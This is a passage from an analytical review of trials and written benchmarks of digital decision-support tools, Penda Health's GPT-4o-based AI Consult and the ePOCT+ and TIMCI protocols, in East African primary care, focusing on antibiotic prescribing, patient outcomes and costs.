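Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven about patients whose officer had the tool and five about the others, with one death in each group. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing an officer without the tool. The model was running for comparison, with its output hidden from the officer, and produced several red alerts calling for a closer check of the heart and lungs. The other patient who died was an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen, whose officer had the tool. The model produced red alerts recommending oxygen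 and another look at the child's breathing, but nobody knows whether the officer saw them, because red alerts did not display reliably in those first weeks.

Korom and colleagues judge both deaths potentially preventable if officers had used the tool correctly, and they say its advice did not actively cause harm in any of the 12 reports. They treat both deaths as evidence of what the tool could do. This is reasonable for the young adult because the alerts' recommendations fit the patient's condition. A red alert before a death means little by itself, since red alerts were so common.

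The infant's death is harder to count in the tool's favour. The alert may never have reached the screen, which would be a failure of the product even if the model's advice was right. The tool also failed to prevent lesser harm in three other reports, including one in which an officer prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. The study could not have detected a rare danger, because it had only 12 reports, all of them depended on somebody noticing a problem, and Penda's own team reviewed them.

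### Written tests in Rwanda and Kenya

Researchers have also compared written answers from language models with those from doctors and nurses, using questions from the people who would use the tools. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts to record questions about typical patients in Kinyarwanda, the national language. Nurses rejected the unclear or incomplete questions, which left 5,609. Rwandan general practitioners and senior nurses then wrote answers, as did five models: Gemini-2-Flash, GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Meditron-70B, a medical model. The health workers trained in December 2024 and the researchers submitted the paper in June 2025, so the models date from that period.

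Experts scored the answers to 506 of the questions from 1 to 5 on 11 measures, including possible harm, missing information, irrelevant content and understanding of local conditions. On the questions in English, Gemini-2 averaged 4.56, GPT-4o 4.53, o3-mini 4.49, DeepSeek R1 4.16 and Meditron 3.99. Every model scored higher than the doctors and nurses, and Gemini-2 scored an average of 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners. Its scores varied little between topics, from 4.32 on water and sanitation to 4.63 on mental health, while the general practitioners' ranged from 3.42 to 3.99. These results are some of the better evidence for the claim that language models can cover almost any complaint.

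The researchers asked the models 105 of the questions in Kinyarwanda. Meditron's answers were unusable, and the other four models lost an average of 0.15 points, which still left them ahead of the humans. PATH's learning agenda cites less encouraging tests, in which GPT-4o scored 12 to 20 percentage points lower on medical reasoning in African and South Asian languages than in English. The measures differ, so both findings may be right. The Rwandan test was also easier than a village visit would be, because linguists corrected the transcripts of the recordings before the models received them.

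*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test in Kenya. Nurses in three counties wrote short descriptions of patients, and 51 doctors, more than half with under a year's experience, replied with advice. In July and August 2025, the researchers gave 507 of the descriptions to GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini-2.5-Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma. Six Kenyan family physicians then scored all the answers without being told who or what had written them.

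The models scored higher than doctors on nine of the 11 measures and about the same on the other two, which were avoiding irrelevant content and avoiding demographic bias. The gap was widest on omissions of critical information, where doctors averaged 2.58 and the models between 4.16 and 4.68 (higher means fewer omissions). On the severity of possible harm from following the advice, doctors scored 3.16 and the models at least 4.29 (higher means less severe harm). OpenAI's o3 did best on most measures.

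Part of this gap comes from how the researchers set up the comparison. The doctors were advising a trained nurse and wrote a median of 100 words by hand. The researchers told the models to answer as a professor of primary healthcare, and their median answers ran from 377 to 1,015 words. A longer answer can include more of the points a scorer might look for, and its length and style probably revealed that a model wrote it. A busy nurse might prefer the shorter answer, as Penda's officers preferred the summarised consult. Still, length alone does not explain why the models' advice also seemed less likely to cause harm.

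Published tests lag well behind the models. Newer systems have replaced everything in the Kenyan test, and some later publications used even weaker models. Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026) put 200 Nigerian questions on maternal health and vaccination to small models built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, in *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare*. Another Nigerian study, *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, used ChatGPT-3.5. Supporters can fairly say that these results understate what a clinic could install today. Penda designed AI Consult to allow the model to be replaced, and OpenAI already wrote in July 2025 that "model performance is no longer the limiting factor". OpenAI sells the models, but the scores above 4 in both written tests also support its claim.

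### Are written tests a guide to care?

Critics object that answering a written question is much easier than caring for a patient, because the question already contains the necessary details. In Rwanda, the community health workers spent a day learning to set out a case in a fixed order, and nurses then removed 1,534 questions that did not meet the standard. In a real visit, someone has to count the child's breaths, notice that the number matters and type it in. The models also answered only once, so they could not ask for a missing detail or learn that the pharmacy had run out of the drug. Mwaniki and colleagues accept much of this and add that the doctors' low scores may partly reflect sensible allowances for what a rural clinic can do.

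Supporters reply that the written tests have a narrower purpose, which is to check whether the advice is good enough to be worth offering, and that they can do this without putting a patient at risk. If a model did worse on these tests than a newly qualified doctor, there would be no need to try it in a clinic. In *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers*, PATH describes a cautious next step, a "silent" trial in Rwanda that gathers evidence on the model's answers before any deployment. PATH has an interest here, since its staff helped to write both tests and it has proposed a tool to the Rwandan government.

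The stronger reply is that AI Consult has already run in real visits, with hurried notes and patients waiting, and the physicians still found fewer errors. But the improvement was much smaller than one might expect from the written tests, because good advice helps only when an officer reads it and changes the plan. The later Kenyan trial, also with GPT-4o, found no significant reduction in treatment failure. Although the written tests are good evidence about the quality of the advice, they are weak evidence that patients will recover more often.

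### Cents per visit

The evidence supports the claim by supporters that the model is cheap. In the Kenyan trial, GPT-4o cost an average of US$0.04 per patient, which would be about $16,000 a year for Penda's 400,000 visits. In the written tests, a single model answer cost about a third of a cent in English in Rwanda, slightly more in Kinyarwanda, and between 0.8 and 1.7 cents in Kenya for the three models with a price per answer. A doctor's answer cost about $5.43 in Rwanda and $3.35 in Kenya. AI Consult costs more per visit than a single answer partly because it calls the model repeatedly (seven or eight times per visit in the 2025 study) and sends the full instructions each time.

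The fee for the model, however, is only a small part of the cost. A clinic also needs computers, an electronic record and a steady internet connection, and Penda's officers complained of delays when the network failed. If a visit takes 3.4 minutes longer, as in the 2025 study, the extra staff time costs more than the model for any officer who earns over about 70 cents an hour. The later trial found a median of 11 minutes with and without the tool, so this cost may shrink as officers get used to the tool.

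Checking a language model's answers could cost far more than producing them. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers. If each asked one question every working day, the model's answers in Kinyarwanda would cost roughly $66,000 a year. Rutunda and colleagues estimate that having experts check every answer would cost over $13 million, even at a tenth of the rate they paid their own evaluators. They therefore want researchers to develop automated ways to check answers once a tool is in use.

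## Antibiotics and patient outcomes with protocols

Researchers have tested protocols for sick children in working clinics for more than a decade, usually counting how many children leave with an antibiotic and how many are still ill a week later. Antibiotic prescribing was very low in the ALMANACH trial, one of the early studies. *A novel electronic algorithm using host biomarker point-of-care tests* then compared e-POCT with ALMANACH at nine outpatient clinics in Dar es Salaam, where feverish children under five were randomly assigned to one of the two tools. Kulinkina and colleagues report that 11% of children in the e-POCT group received an antibiotic.

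Both trials took place under controlled research conditions, so they could not show what would happen in an ordinary clinic with a long queue. To find out, researchers ran two much larger trials of ePOCT+, the next tool in the series.

### ePOCT+ in Tanzania

*A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care* (Tan, Kavishe and colleagues, 2023) reports a cluster-randomised trial of ePOCT+. The trial randomly assigned whole clinics instead of individual children, so health workers did not have to follow the tool for one child and ignore it for the next. A statistician randomly selected 40 of 68 eligible clinics in two regions and gave half of them ePOCT+. Between December 2021 and October 2022, the trial enrolled 44,306 consultations with sick children under 15.

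The ePOCT+ clinics received CRP tests, haemoglobin tests, pulse oximeters and training as well as the software. Mentors visited every two or three months and phoned or messaged three or four times a month. They also shared dashboard figures showing staff how their antibiotic prescribing compared with that of other clinics. The comparison clinics got tablets for recording visits and the same IMCI refresher course, but no advice from the software and no dashboard.

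Health workers prescribed an antibiotic in 23.2% of first visits for an illness in the ePOCT+ clinics and in 70.1% in the other clinics. After adjusting for differences between the clinics and their patients, the gap was 46.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 35.2 to 57.6). The gap was largest for coughs and breathing trouble, at 62 points, and smallest for infants under two months, at about 25.

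These figures leave out every visit in which the health worker did not record a final treatment on the tablet. Nearly a quarter of visits in the ePOCT+ clinics were left out for this reason, and health workers may well have abandoned the tool when they wanted to give an antibiotic. Tan and colleagues repeated the analysis for all visits (an "intention-to-treat" analysis), assuming that every unrecorded visit ended with an antibiotic. This way, about 42% of children in the ePOCT+ clinics got one, compared with about 73% in the others, and the adjusted difference fell to 34.2 percentage points. The assumption is harsh, since some of those children surely went home without antibiotics, but the effect is still large.

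### Did withholding antibiotics leave more children ill?

No trial can prove that two groups recover equally often, and a small trial can easily miss a real difference. The researchers therefore fixed in advance how much worse the ePOCT+ clinics could do and still pass, a limit called the non-inferiority margin. They expected about 3% of children to have a "clinical failure" by day 7, meaning that the family said the child was neither cured nor better, or the child had been hospitalized unexpectedly. They set the margin at 1.3 times the rate in usual care, allowing a rise from 3% to 3.9%. The ePOCT+ clinics would pass only if the whole confidence interval, not just the best estimate, was below 1.3.

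ePOCT+ passed comfortably. Clinical failure occurred in 3.7% of children in the ePOCT+ clinics and 3.8% in the others, a ratio of 0.97 after adjustment, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.10. In absolute terms, the data allow for at most about 3 extra failures per 1,000 children, while about 460 fewer of those children got an antibiotic. Even at the pessimistic end, that is one extra failure for every 150 or so courses avoided.

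The result is weaker evidence about the few children who are dangerously ill. Most children with a cold recover within a week whatever treatment they get, so harm to a handful with serious infections could go unnoticed among thousands of recoveries. Nine children died in the ePOCT+ clinics and 11 in the others, but with so few deaths the confidence interval for the effect runs from a fall of about three-quarters to a rise of 84%. The researchers could not determine the outcomes of about 15% of the children. They also note that a trial would have to be very large to detect a difference in deaths.

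### ePOCT+ in Rwanda

Kulinkina and colleagues repeated the experiment in 32 health centres in western Rwanda, where nurses see the children. The trial included 59,921 consultations between December 2021 and April 2023, of which 47,822 were for a new illness. In visits completed on the tablet, nurses using ePOCT+ prescribed antibiotics to 24.5% of children, compared with 70.5% for nurses without it. These rates were almost identical to those in Tanzania.

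The team divided the centres in this trial by location rather than at random, while balancing patient numbers and infrastructure, because it wanted a gradual introduction like one a government would run. Random assignment tends to even out differences between groups, including unmeasured ones. Without it, the centres that started with ePOCT+ may have differed in ways that affect prescribing. They had more outpatient staff (9.3 on average, compared with 7.8) and fewer young patients each month, so their nurses probably had more time for each child.

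Three comparisons partly make up for this:

- For five months, 16 centres used ePOCT+ while the other 16 gave usual care. Antibiotic prescribing was 46 points lower with ePOCT+.
- The usual-care centres then received the tool, so the researchers could compare each centre with its own past. Prescribing fell by 43 points.
- The original ePOCT+ centres kept the tool for another five months, which showed whether the effect lasted.

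Comparing the same centres before and after avoids the differences between places that can distort a comparison between centres, but seasons and other changes over time can distort it instead. Both comparisons showed a fall of more than 40 points, and two unrelated biases are unlikely to have each produced one that large. When the researchers counted every unfinished visit as one with an antibiotic, as in Tanzania, the falls were smaller, from 80.0% to 43.3% between centres and from 80.0% to 53.3% before and after.

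The results for patients are less reassuring than in Tanzania. In completed visits, clinical failure was 1.07 times as common with ePOCT+ as without it (interval 0.97 to 1.18), which passes the same non-inferiority test with a margin of 1.3. Among all the children the researchers could follow up, the ratio was 1.14 (interval 1.02 to 1.26). This also passes, because 1.26 is below 1.3, but the whole interval is above 1, so chance would not easily explain the higher failure rate in the ePOCT+ centres.

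Hospital admissions are a bigger concern. In the ePOCT+ centres, 43 of 6,520 children (0.66%) died or were later admitted to hospital without a referral, compared with 25 of 6,932 (0.36%) under usual care. Nearly all were admissions; three children died in one group and one in the other. Kulinkina and colleagues suspect that the ePOCT+ centres saw sicker children to begin with, because the before-and-after comparison showed no significant difference.

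That may be right, but the before-and-after comparison also shows an increase. The share rose from 0.36% to 0.58% once the usual-care centres got the tool, with an interval for the ratio of 0.94 to 2.85. Total hospital admissions among all the children followed up at those centres also rose by about a third, which was just statistically significant. The Tanzanian trial, which was randomised, had 57 unreferred admissions with ePOCT+ and 50 without, which makes a doubling unlikely but a moderate increase still possible. The Rwandan children's recovery is also somewhat reassuring. Most of those admitted without a referral were cured or better by day 7, and they recovered equally often whether or not they had got an antibiotic at the first visit.

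Some of the extra admissions may be a good sign, because nurses who detect more illness should send more children to hospital. Nurses using ePOCT+ classified 12% to 13% of children as severely ill, compared with under 1% without it. They also found anaemia in about 8% of children and malnutrition in about 5%, both of which they had hardly ever recorded before. However, detecting more illness cannot explain the admissions that happened without a referral.

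### What observers saw in the consulting room

Both trials relied on health workers to report their own prescriptions. *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm* describes a check on this at 18 of the 40 Tanzanian clinics. Clinical officers working for the researchers sat in on 450 visits with children under five, half of them in ePOCT+ clinics. They saw antibiotics prescribed in 37.3% of visits with ePOCT+ and 76.4% without. On the same days, health workers at those clinics reported prescribing them in 30.6% and 67.8% of visits.

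Health workers therefore seem to have under-reported antibiotics by similar amounts in both groups, so the difference between the groups still holds, but the headline figure of 23% looks too low. Kulinkina and colleagues likewise think the true reduction in Rwanda is probably close to the one in their all-visits analysis. Judging by all these figures, the ePOCT+ package probably lowers antibiotic prescribing from over 70% to about 40%, roughly halving it rather than cutting it by two-thirds.

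The observers mainly recorded whether health workers checked 14 major IMCI symptoms and signs. Health workers checked 46.4% of them with ePOCT+ and 26.3% in usual care, a difference of 15 percentage points after adjustment. Among the individual checks, only those for weight, arm circumference and paleness showed statistically significant improvement. Health workers measured the breathing rate in 29% of the children who needed it and asked about convulsions in 33%.

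These numbers are surprising because the software requires an answer about nearly all of these signs before the health worker can continue, and health workers used it from start to finish in 95% of the observed visits. They must often have entered an answer without making the check. The software lets them estimate a breathing rate, and many may have judged that a child who was smiling and playing was not struggling for breath. That may often be harmless, but it means that the software was frequently applying its rules to guesses, and that better examinations can explain only a small part of the fall in antibiotic use.

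The researchers also used the observers' records to judge whether each prescribing decision was appropriate. Decisions were appropriate in 81.9% of visits with ePOCT+ and 51.4% of visits without it. The assessors did not know which clinics had the tool, but they judged each decision against the health worker's own diagnosis. If a health worker mistook a child's pneumonia for a cold and prescribed no antibiotics, the decision would therefore count as appropriate.

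### How much did the rules do?

No ePOCT+ trial tested the software without the tests, the mentors and the dashboards, so the whole effect can't be credited to the software. Evidence about the separate parts has to come from other studies.

The best of these studies is part of TIMCI, a project that introduced pulse oximeters and protocols in four countries. In *Effectiveness of introducing pulse oximetry and clinical decision support algorithms*, Beynon, Mhalu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 66 Tanzanian clinics to usual care, oximeters alone, or oximeters with a protocol. The package they list contains no CRP test. Across the trial, which also covered India, about 74% of children aged two months to five years in usual care got an antibiotic. Prescribing was slightly lower in both other groups, but neither difference was statistically significant.

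This result complicates the case for protocols. Health workers used the TIMCI protocol in 75% of visits, about as often as their colleagues used ePOCT+, so the difference was not due to the tablets going unused. In a companion paper also called *Effectiveness of introducing pulse oximetry and clinical decision support algorithms*, Langet, Faye and colleagues (2025) describe the tools in the two Tanzanian trials as almost the same. They point to other differences: ePOCT+ clinics got more training and mentoring, with more emphasis on antibiotics, and the trials took place in different districts and measured prescriptions differently. Measurement is unlikely to be the main reason, because independent observers also saw a large effect of ePOCT+.

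Langet and colleagues found that antibiotic prescribing fell in Kenya and Senegal, where the protocol again came with oximeters but without CRP tests. Among children aged two months to five years, it fell from 84.3% to 55.6% in Kenya and from 63.7% to 42.5% in Senegal, and recovery did not get worse. These are before-and-after figures with no comparison clinics. The children who came later were also less ill (7% had a danger sign, compared with 12% earlier), which would have lowered prescribing somewhat even without a new tool. After adjustment for such differences, the reductions were 28 percentage points in Kenya and 14 in Senegal.

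The table compares the studies across all visits. For the two ePOCT+ trials, it counts each unfinished visit as an antibiotic.

| Trial | Comparison | CRP test | Protocol used | Children given antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ePOCT+, Tanzania | Randomised | Yes | 76% | 42%, against 73% |
| ePOCT+, Rwanda | Between centres, not randomised | Yes | 75% | 43%, against 80% |
| TIMCI, Tanzania | Randomised | No | 75% | No significant change |
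| TIMCI, Kenya | Before and after | No | 77% | 56%, against 84% |
| TIMCI, Senegal | Before and after | No | 41% | 43%, against 64% |

The oximeter probably contributed little to the fall in antibiotics, because health workers used it on only 15% of children with a cough in the observed ePOCT+ visits. *The impact of pulse oximetry on diagnosis, management and outcomes*, a review, describes a study of mobile clinics in Malawi in which adding oximetry to IMCI roughly halved prescribing. But health workers there measured oxygen in only 30% of the children. Even withholding antibiotics from all of those children would hardly have halved the total, so something else must have changed as well.

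The CRP test is a more plausible cause of the lower prescribing. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference in prescribing between e-POCT and ALMANACH to the CRP test and other changes in the rules, though that trial cannot separate the effect of the test from that of the new rules. The test reduces prescribing much less when used alone. *C-reactive protein point-of-care testing in primary care* cites a 2022 review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical trials, in which CRP testing cut antibiotic prescribing for adults by 23%. The same relative cut would have lowered prescribing at the Tanzanian clinics from 70% to 54%.

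The effect of the test may also fade. *Implementation of C-Reactive Protein Point-of-Care Testing for Respiratory Tract Infections* reports reductions in antibiotic prescribing of 6.3% to 22% in initial studies, but only 1.1% to 5% in follow-ups of a year or more. The reductions were larger when clinicians also learned how to talk to patients about antibiotics. University of Oxford's *International trial finds rapid diagnostic testing alone does not reduce antibiotic prescribing* (2026) reports that testing was not enough by itself in a trial in 13 European countries. These studies mostly come from richer health systems, so they are only a rough guide to what would happen in a Tanzanian dispensary.

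Antibiotic prescribing in Rwanda also fell sharply for skin complaints, for which nurses had given antibiotics in nearly 90% of visits. A CRP result presumably matters less for a skin complaint than for a cough, so the rules or the mentoring must have caused much of that drop.

The mentoring's contribution is not yet known. *Impact of a Real-time Mentoring Tool on Antibiotic Prescription (medAL-mentor)* (2023) describes a separate trial that the ePOCT+ team ran in Tanzania to test its dashboard and feedback. Veeva's trial directory entry, *Impact of a real time mentoring tool on antibiotic prescription*, lists the trial as completed, but the results do not seem to be public yet.

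Results from other countries also suggest that rules on a tablet are not enough to reduce antibiotic use substantially. Tan and colleagues list protocols that reduced it less than ePOCT+ did, or not at all, in routine health programmes in Nigeria, Afghanistan, Burkina Faso and South Africa, and in a controlled study in Uganda. Their possible explanations include narrower rules without a CRP test, less mentoring, more malaria, and differences in health workers' skills and willingness to follow the advice.

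The most plausible explanation is that the rules help health workers recognize when an antibiotic is unnecessary, the test makes that advice easier to believe, and the mentors and dashboards encourage them to follow it. Each part probably makes the others more effective, much as coaching did for the language model at Penda Health. A health ministry that installed only the software could reasonably expect anything from no change in antibiotic prescribing, as in the Tanzanian TIMCI clinics, to a fall of about 28 points, as in Kenya.

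### Children who never reach hospital

The TIMCI trial does show a protocol changing decisions about the sickest children. Among children aged two months to five years with blood oxygen under 90%, Tanzanian health workers who had only an oximeter urgently referred 16 of 91, while those who also had the protocol referred 46 of 93. Since both groups had the oximeter, this is fairly good evidence that the rules themselves made health workers more likely to refer, although they still referred only about half of these children.

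The better decisions did not lead to better outcomes. Families reported that only nine of the 46 referred children reached a hospital, and the researchers found no record that any of the 46 received oxygen there. Beynon and colleagues attribute this to the cost and difficulty of the journey, families' doubts about hospitals, and the quality of care on arrival. Take-up of referrals was also low in the ePOCT+ trials. Only 17% of the children referred in the Tanzanian clinics went into hospital within a week, and in Rwanda the share was under 15%.

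Severe complications (death, or a hospital stay that was late or had no referral) were, if anything, slightly more common in the TIMCI clinics with new tools. Among children aged two months to five years, they affected about 0.1% in usual care and 0.3% with the oximeter, a small but statistically significant increase. The rate was also 0.3% with the protocol and oximeter together, but that increase could be due to chance.

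Beynon and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that recognising severe illness can leave some children with less treatment. A health worker who recognises it gives a single dose and refers the child, who gets nothing more if the family goes home instead. A health worker who misses the severity may prescribe a full course of tablets, which could do the child more good. The researchers have not shown that this happened, and the clinics with new tools may have had sicker patients or failed to record some referrals. But a rule to refer a child depends on the family being able to reach a hospital, which a protocol's designers cannot guarantee.

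### Whether health workers keep using it

Use of the tools varied with working conditions. In Rwanda, the first group of centres completed 75% of visits in ePOCT+ throughout the ten months, but the group that started later completed only 64%. Kulinkina and colleagues attribute the difference to staff turnover and heavy patient loads in the more remote district. In Senegal, health workers went on strike two weeks after the TIMCI tools arrived and stayed on strike until the study ended, which helps to explain why staff used the protocol for only 41% of children. The Rwandan nurses appreciated the support but spent longer with each patient when using the tools, according to Michigan Public's *Can a digital tablet cut back a country's overuse of antibiotics?* (2026).

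Nurses who used ePOCT+ did not always follow it. They rejected about a quarter of the diagnoses it proposed, and about a quarter of the antibiotics they prescribed were ones it had not recommended. Without those prescriptions, the antibiotic prescribing rate in completed visits would have been about 18% instead of 24.5%. Kulinkina and colleagues hope that stronger supervision could bring the rate close to the 11% seen in the e-POCT trial. That seems optimistic, because ePOCT+ recommends antibiotics at a lower CRP level than e-POCT did.

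The effect lasted throughout the trials. In the Rwandan centres that had ePOCT+ from the start, health workers prescribed antibiotics in 24.5% of completed visits in the first five months and 28.3% in the next five. In Tanzania, prescribing seemed to keep falling over the 11 months. Mentors kept visiting and sending out comparisons the whole time, so these figures cannot show what happens after they leave.

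Swiss TPH's *Digital decision support tool reduces antibiotic prescription by more than 60%* (2026), a statement from the institute that led the Rwandan trial, reports that Rwanda's public health insurer also saw the reduction in its own prescribing data. Those data do not depend on what nurses typed into ePOCT+, but the statement gives no figures from the insurer. The team has given the health ministry the web version of ePOCT+ for possible use in the planned national record system. If the ministry introduces it without the visits and dashboards, the rollout will test the software alone, which the trials did not do.

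## Antibiotics and patient outcomes with language models

The Kenyan trial of AI Consult came closer than the ePOCT+ trials to testing software alone. Some of Penda Health's clinical officers got advice from a language model and others did not, but neither group got a new blood test, a visiting mentor or a reward for following the advice. Agweyu and colleagues ran the trial from 22 April to 16 July 2025, using version 2 of the tool and the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. They found no clear improvement in patients' recovery and almost no change in antibiotic prescribing.

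### How the trial worked

A statistician randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics, 52 to work with the tool and 51 without it. Assigning patients instead would have blurred the comparison, because officers could have applied what they learned from the tool's alerts to patients assigned to care without it. The trial excluded people who came for planned visits, such as vaccinations, and those who needed emergency care on arrival. Most of the remaining patients had ordinary acute illnesses: 60% had a feverish or infectious illness and 35% had a respiratory one, and some had both.

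Research assistants who did not know which officers had the tool phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment failure meant a patient came back with the same symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm, such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Two family physicians from a panel of six independently judged each reported event from a summary that left out the officer's group.

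The researchers lost track of only 90 of the 9,691 patients enrolled, a far smaller share than in Penda's earlier quality-improvement study, in which about 60% of patients did not respond. They also excluded 254 patients who had seen more than one officer, which left 9,347 for the main analysis. Excluding these patients could bias the result if the tool made officers more likely to call in a colleague, but the numbers excluded were similar in the two groups (130 with the tool and 124 without).

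The trial was also more independent of OpenAI than the earlier study. The Gates Foundation funded the trial and PATH sponsored it. OpenAI gave Penda free computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no part in the trial's design or analysis. Agweyu and colleagues disclose that two of them hold stock options in Penda.

### Why the raw and adjusted results differ

Treatment failed in 102 of the 4,693 patients whose officer had the tool (2.2%) and in 94 of the 4,654 others (2.0%). The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not, and an odds ratio below 1 favours the tool. The raw ratio is about 1.08, so patients did very slightly worse with the tool. The main analysis, which adjusts for the clinic and the officer, favours the tool instead, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to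 1.08).

Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but their table of patients suggests a likely cause. The two groups were almost equal in size overall but very unequal within clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at clinics like Zimmerman, for reasons unrelated to the software, the tool's group would have a higher total even if the tool helped at every clinic. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen:

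| Invented clinic | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both together | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The failure rate is a quarter lower with the tool at each clinic but higher when the clinics are combined, because most of the tool's patients attended the clinic where failure was common. This is known as Simpson's paradox. The adjusted analysis mostly avoids it by comparing patients within the same clinic. It also stops a few officers with many failures from dominating the result, as they can in a simple count.

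The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but no adjustment can fully remove chance differences between the officers who got the tool and those who didn't. There were only about six officers per clinic, so at some clinics the more careful ones may have got the tool by luck. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but some agreement was expected because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all clinics.

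The best estimate is that the tool prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. If the estimate is right, the tool prevents one failure for every 200 patients, at a total cost of about $8 in model fees, which many health ministries would gladly pay. But the result is also compatible with no benefit, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a much larger effect, a halving of failures.

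Deaths and hospital admissions were too rare to show whether the tool affected them. They occurred in 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it, and independent reviewers did not attribute any of them to the tool.

### Better records, similar recovery

The tool improved what officers wrote. The physicians rated the records of 2,000 visits, and with the tool, the odds of an "appropriate" rating were 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan and 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis. Agweyu and colleagues take this as strong evidence of better care. However, the software let officers copy the model's suggestions into the record, so the physicians may sometimes have been rating the model's words instead of the officer's decisions.

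Penda's earlier study also found better records without a clear difference in how patients felt. Perhaps the records improved more than the care did, or most patients would have recovered despite the mistakes. Both are probably partly true, but neither study can show how much each matters.

The trial also looked at high blood pressure and diabetes in adults. A children's protocol does not cover these conditions, so a language model's wider range ought to help most here. Officers with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults assessed, compared with 5.5% for the other officers. This difference could be due to chance. Results were also similar for malnutrition in children under five, which children's protocols do cover. Officers with the tool diagnosed it in 38% of those checked, compared with 36% for the others.

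Officers with the tool classified fewer patients as at risk of diabetes, 50% compared with 54% for officers without it. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the model had already identified some of these patients as having diabetes, so officers no longer counted them as at risk. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the number of diabetes diagnoses, which was almost the same in both groups (32 with the tool and 33 without), while the number at risk differed by 131 patients.

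### Similar prescribing, slightly lower spending

Agweyu and colleagues report that officers with the tool prescribed an antibiotic to 110 of 145 patients with a temperature of at least 38°C (76%), compared with 135 of 170 (79%) for officers without it. The physicians judged the decision to prescribe or withhold an antibiotic correct for 42% of patients seen with the tool and 46% of those seen without it. The odds ratio for a correct decision was 0.86, with an interval from 0.48 to 1.55, so the trial does not show an improvement but cannot rule one out.

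Most of these antibiotics seem to have been unnecessary. The physicians considered an antibiotic appropriate for only 29 of the 145 patients in the tool's group and 48 of the 170 in the other group. If they were right, at least 81 of the 110 prescriptions with the tool and at least 87 of the 135 without it were unnecessary.

These 315 patients were a small part of the trial, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest effect. A simple calculation from the counts gives a range from about 13 percentage points less antibiotic use with the tool to 6 points more. The true range is probably somewhat wider, because patients of the same officer tend to get similar treatment. Even so, the data make a fall as large as the one in the Tanzanian ePOCT+ trial unlikely, since that fall was 34 points even in the trial's most pessimistic analysis.

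Spending on antibiotics did fall slightly, averaging $3.71 per patient with the tool and $3.85 without it. The adjusted difference was 15 cents, with an interval from 4 to 25 cents. Agweyu and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The spending data cover every patient in the trial, so they can reveal a change too small to detect among 315 people. Alternatively, officers may have chosen cheaper antibiotics while prescribing them just as often.

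The first explanation fits the numbers. A saving of 15 cents is about 4% of the antibiotic bill, so if the drugs cost the same as before, 4% fewer courses would account for it. Among feverish patients, a 4% reduction would lower the prescribing rate from 79% to about 76%, which is what the trial found. The match may be a coincidence, but the spending and prescribing results do not conflict.

The second explanation also has some support. Among patients who did need an antibiotic, the physicians found a poor or unsafe prescription in 5 of 29 with the tool (17%) and 14 of 48 without it (29%). The model may therefore help more with choosing a drug than with deciding whether to give one, though these numbers are very small. A switch to cheaper drugs could also matter for resistance if those drugs were older and acted on fewer kinds of bacteria, but spending figures cannot show whether they did.

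Agweyu and colleagues slightly overstate the evidence when they attribute the saving to "reduced antibiotic prescribing", since they had just suggested that officers might have prescribed as often as before. They also made the comparison after the trial, for several categories of drug, without correcting for the number of comparisons, so chance could have produced the difference. If the difference is real, the saving exceeds the 4 cents per patient that Penda paid for the model, though that fee is only part of the tool's cost.

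### Why officers kept prescribing

Agweyu and colleagues suggest that prescribing for fever stayed the same either because the habit is deeply ingrained or because the group of feverish patients was small. The small group can explain why the trial might have missed a modest fall in prescribing, but not why there was no large one. Health workers in Tanzania and Rwanda had the same strong habit, giving antibiotics to about 70% of children, but they changed it substantially in the ePOCT+ trials. The strength of the habit therefore does not by itself explain why AI Consult failed to change it when the ePOCT+ package succeeded.

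Penda's instructions to the model may be part of the explanation. They call for a red alert when an officer prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed viral illness, but officers can rarely confirm that a fever is viral, so the model has little basis for flagging the antibiotic.

The timing of the advice may also matter. ePOCT+ proposes a treatment, and a nurse who wants to add an antibiotic has to depart from it. AI Consult checks the drugs after the officer has entered them, and by then the officer may already have promised the patient an antibiotic. Officers could also ignore AI Consult's advice, and fully followed only about a fifth of the red alerts that the physicians reviewed.

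The researchers give other reasons why the trial may have underestimated the tool's benefits. Officers with and without the tool worked in the same clinics and could share what they learned. Penda's standards were also already high, with regular audits and feedback, which left less room for improvement. High standards may well have limited the effect on treatment failure, which was already only 2%, but they cannot explain the antibiotic result, because most feverish patients still got an antibiotic they did not need.

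Sharing between officers may have affected the results more than it first seems, and earlier use of AI Consult may also have narrowed the difference between the groups. Penda had offered the tool since February 2024, and its quality-improvement study ended only four days before the trial began. Many officers in the group without the tool had presumably used it before and may have kept some of what they learned. However, this is very unlikely to have hidden a large fall in antibiotic use, since officers without the tool still prescribed antibiotics to 79% of feverish patients.

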